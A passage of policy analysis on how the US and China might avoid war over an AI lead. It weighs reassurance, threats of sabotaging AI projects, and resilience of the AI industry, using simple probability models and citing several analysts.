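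Chinese leaders may have fewer doubts about American intentions. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes overthrown governments that it saw as obstacles to its core interests, and he finds it hard to imagine a promise made now that would bind it later. Yet he also suggests that a dominant United States might leave China alone, because even a confrontation it won would take resources away from a booming economy, end profitable trade and perhaps put American cities at risk.

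Contributors to the RAND volume disagree about whether uncertainty makes war less likely. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to avoid drastic action when they cannot tell how large a lead is or how long it will last. Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity is the main danger, because governments will misjudge each other. In the example, uncertainty makes war less likely when the truth would frighten the rival, and more likely when the truth would calm it. If Fearon is right, the leader has good reason to help its rival learn more about what AI cannot do.

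### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Reassurance is meant to convince the rival that the leader would not abuse a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* instead proposes using threats of sabotage to stop anyone from getting one, a condition it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked.

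Sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its cooling or power.
4. Missiles hit its data centers.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The authors think this condition already exists to some degree, because AI projects are hard to protect. Putting a huge data center underground could take three to five times as long as building one normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, the authors propose that states agree not to fortify data centers, to build them far from cities, to make the steps of escalation clear and to allow inspections. Inspectors could help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, so that rivals don't attack the wrong ones.

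This approach covers the danger that the American government loses control of its AI, which promises of restraint do not address. A rival could fear this even if it trusted the government completely. Suppose the rival is certain that the United States will build superintelligence, sees a 5 percent chance that it will lose control, and considers that outcome as bad as domination. The rival could then accept at most about a 5 percent chance of deliberate abuse, instead of 10. If the chance of losing control were above 10 percent, no promise about intentions would be enough. Officials in a race might accept a risk that high, according to the paper, so a leader that wants to reassure its rival also has to show that it is developing AI carefully.

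Mazarr doubts that states could carry out such threats reliably. He also thinks the threats might encourage racing, because a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block the attack. He considers the nuclear comparison backwards. The Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could benefit from striking first, whereas this strategy depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

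Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose its independence or great-power status if only the United States had superintelligence. In that case, he sees a 60 percent chance that China would launch attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington would yield to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat works as intended.

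The same figures imply a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese attacks and about a 17 percent chance that the United States would refuse to yield after them. Not every refusal would lead to a great-power war. Even so, the risk would be alarming for a policy meant to keep the peace, though the inputs are only one analyst's judgment.

### Making an attack unlikely to work

A third approach would do little to ease the rival's fears but would make it harder for the rival to act on them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. Their priority is to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

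So far the example has assumed that an attack would certainly stop the leader. If it might fail, the rival pays for a war and may face domination anyway. With s as the chance that an attack works, the rival waits if

d × g × a ≤ c / (s × V_B)

If an attack had an even chance of success, the rival would wait at any combined risk up to 20 percent, twice the previous limit. If the chance were one in ten, the rival would gain nothing by attacking, even if it were sure to be dominated otherwise. Resilience can therefore prevent an attack even by a rival that believes none of the leader's promises.

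This works less well against attacks that require very little investment. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI are of this kind, so an attacker may try them even if they will probably fail. Suppose a cyberattack has an expected loss of 1 for the rival, including the risk that it leads to war, and a 20 percent chance of working. The rival would then tolerate a combined risk of only 5 percent. At the original 7.5 percent, it would refrain from war but still try the cyberattack. Neither resilience nor reassurance is likely to stop all sabotage.

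| Approach | Effect on the risk of war | What the leader gives up | What others have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Makes the rival less afraid of abuse | Some freedom to use its advantage | The leader will keep its word |
| Threats of sabotage | Discourages a race, but brings attacks if the threat fails | The chance of a decisive lead, and strong protection for data centers | Rivals can detect and stop a dangerous project, and would dare to |
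| Rideout | Makes an early attack less likely to succeed | Money and some speed | Enough of the AI industry would survive an attack |

Resilience and reassurance are more compatible with each other than either is with threats of sabotage. The leader can disperse and repair its data centers while promising not to attack anyone else's, as Mazarr recommends. But a country that promises to leave its rival's AI alone can't also threaten to sabotage it. The Rideout approach could still frighten a rival if the weapons meant to counter the rival's forces also worked well in an attack, so the leader would have to choose those weapons carefully.

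### Reassurance that makes the rival stronger

Sharing technology could backfire by equipping the rival to attack, as Mueller warns. In the example, suppose the combined risk of domination is 15 percent and an attack has a 50 percent chance of working. The rival would tolerate a risk of up to 20 percent, so it waits. The leader then shares technology that lowers the risk to 12 percent but raises the attack's chance of success to 90 percent. The rival now tolerates only about 11 percent, so it attacks even though it is less afraid than before.

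This is a strong objection to giving away chips or advanced cyber tools, but it hardly applies to promises, oversight by legislators or regular diplomacy, because none of them helps the rival fight. The leader could start with these measures and share technology only if they weren't enough, beginning with technology that has little use in an attack.

### Promises that reveal too much

Any new promise of restraint could alarm a rival, as new rules on secret weapons could, by suggesting that the leader is about to gain a dangerous ability. Patell and Guest accept that such promises could speed up the race, but they think the benefits probably outweigh this risk. A new rule would only be weak evidence of a decisive advantage, because it could just as easily concern a new but much less powerful weapon.

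Their reply is reasonable if the promise does more to reassure the rival than to alarm it. In the first example, suppose the announcement raises the first two chances from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of abuse would have to fall from 0.3 to about 0.2 just to keep the rival as calm as before, and a weak promise might not lower it that far.

The leader can reduce the problem by making the promise before it has any such weapon and including it in a routine update of its rules. It could also follow Mueller's advice not to exaggerate what AI will do for its military power. That would be difficult in the United States, where companies have good commercial reasons to make dramatic claims and the government has much less influence on what people believe about AI.

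### Demands that go beyond survival

Once a leader can bind itself, others have a reason to demand that it do so. Patell and Guest raise this as an open problem. A rival might say that only a binding promise on Taiwan, trade or chip exports would keep it from attacking. A leader with reliable commitment devices could no longer truthfully reply that it was unable to make such a promise.

One proposal is to develop devices that are useful only for enforcing reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A mechanism that detects attacks on nuclear forces, for instance, would be of little use for enforcing a trade agreement. This would help, but a general tool, such as AI that follows treaties, could enforce almost any promise.

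The rival's own incentives also limit what it can extort. Suppose a guarantee of survival lowers the combined risk to 5 percent. The rival then expects to lose 5 by waiting and 10 by going to war, so a threat to attack over chip exports would be hard to believe. But the leader doesn't know how afraid its rival is. A government that believed the risk was 5 percent could claim it was 15 and ask for more.

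The leader could test a rival's claim to be afraid by offering protection that only a frightened state would value, such as inspections of the leader's missile defenses. A rival that showed little interest and kept asking about trade would probably be less afraid than it said. The leader could also ask for the same commitments in return, which would discourage the rival from demanding rules that it would not want to follow itself.

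Demands that a rival sincerely considers matters of survival would be the hardest to judge. China's leaders might regard Taiwan's independence or foreign support for their domestic opponents as threats to the state itself. The United States could promise not to invade China or destroy its nuclear forces without making commitments on either issue. That promise might satisfy Beijing if it mainly feared conquest, but would be much less likely to if it mainly feared losing power at home.
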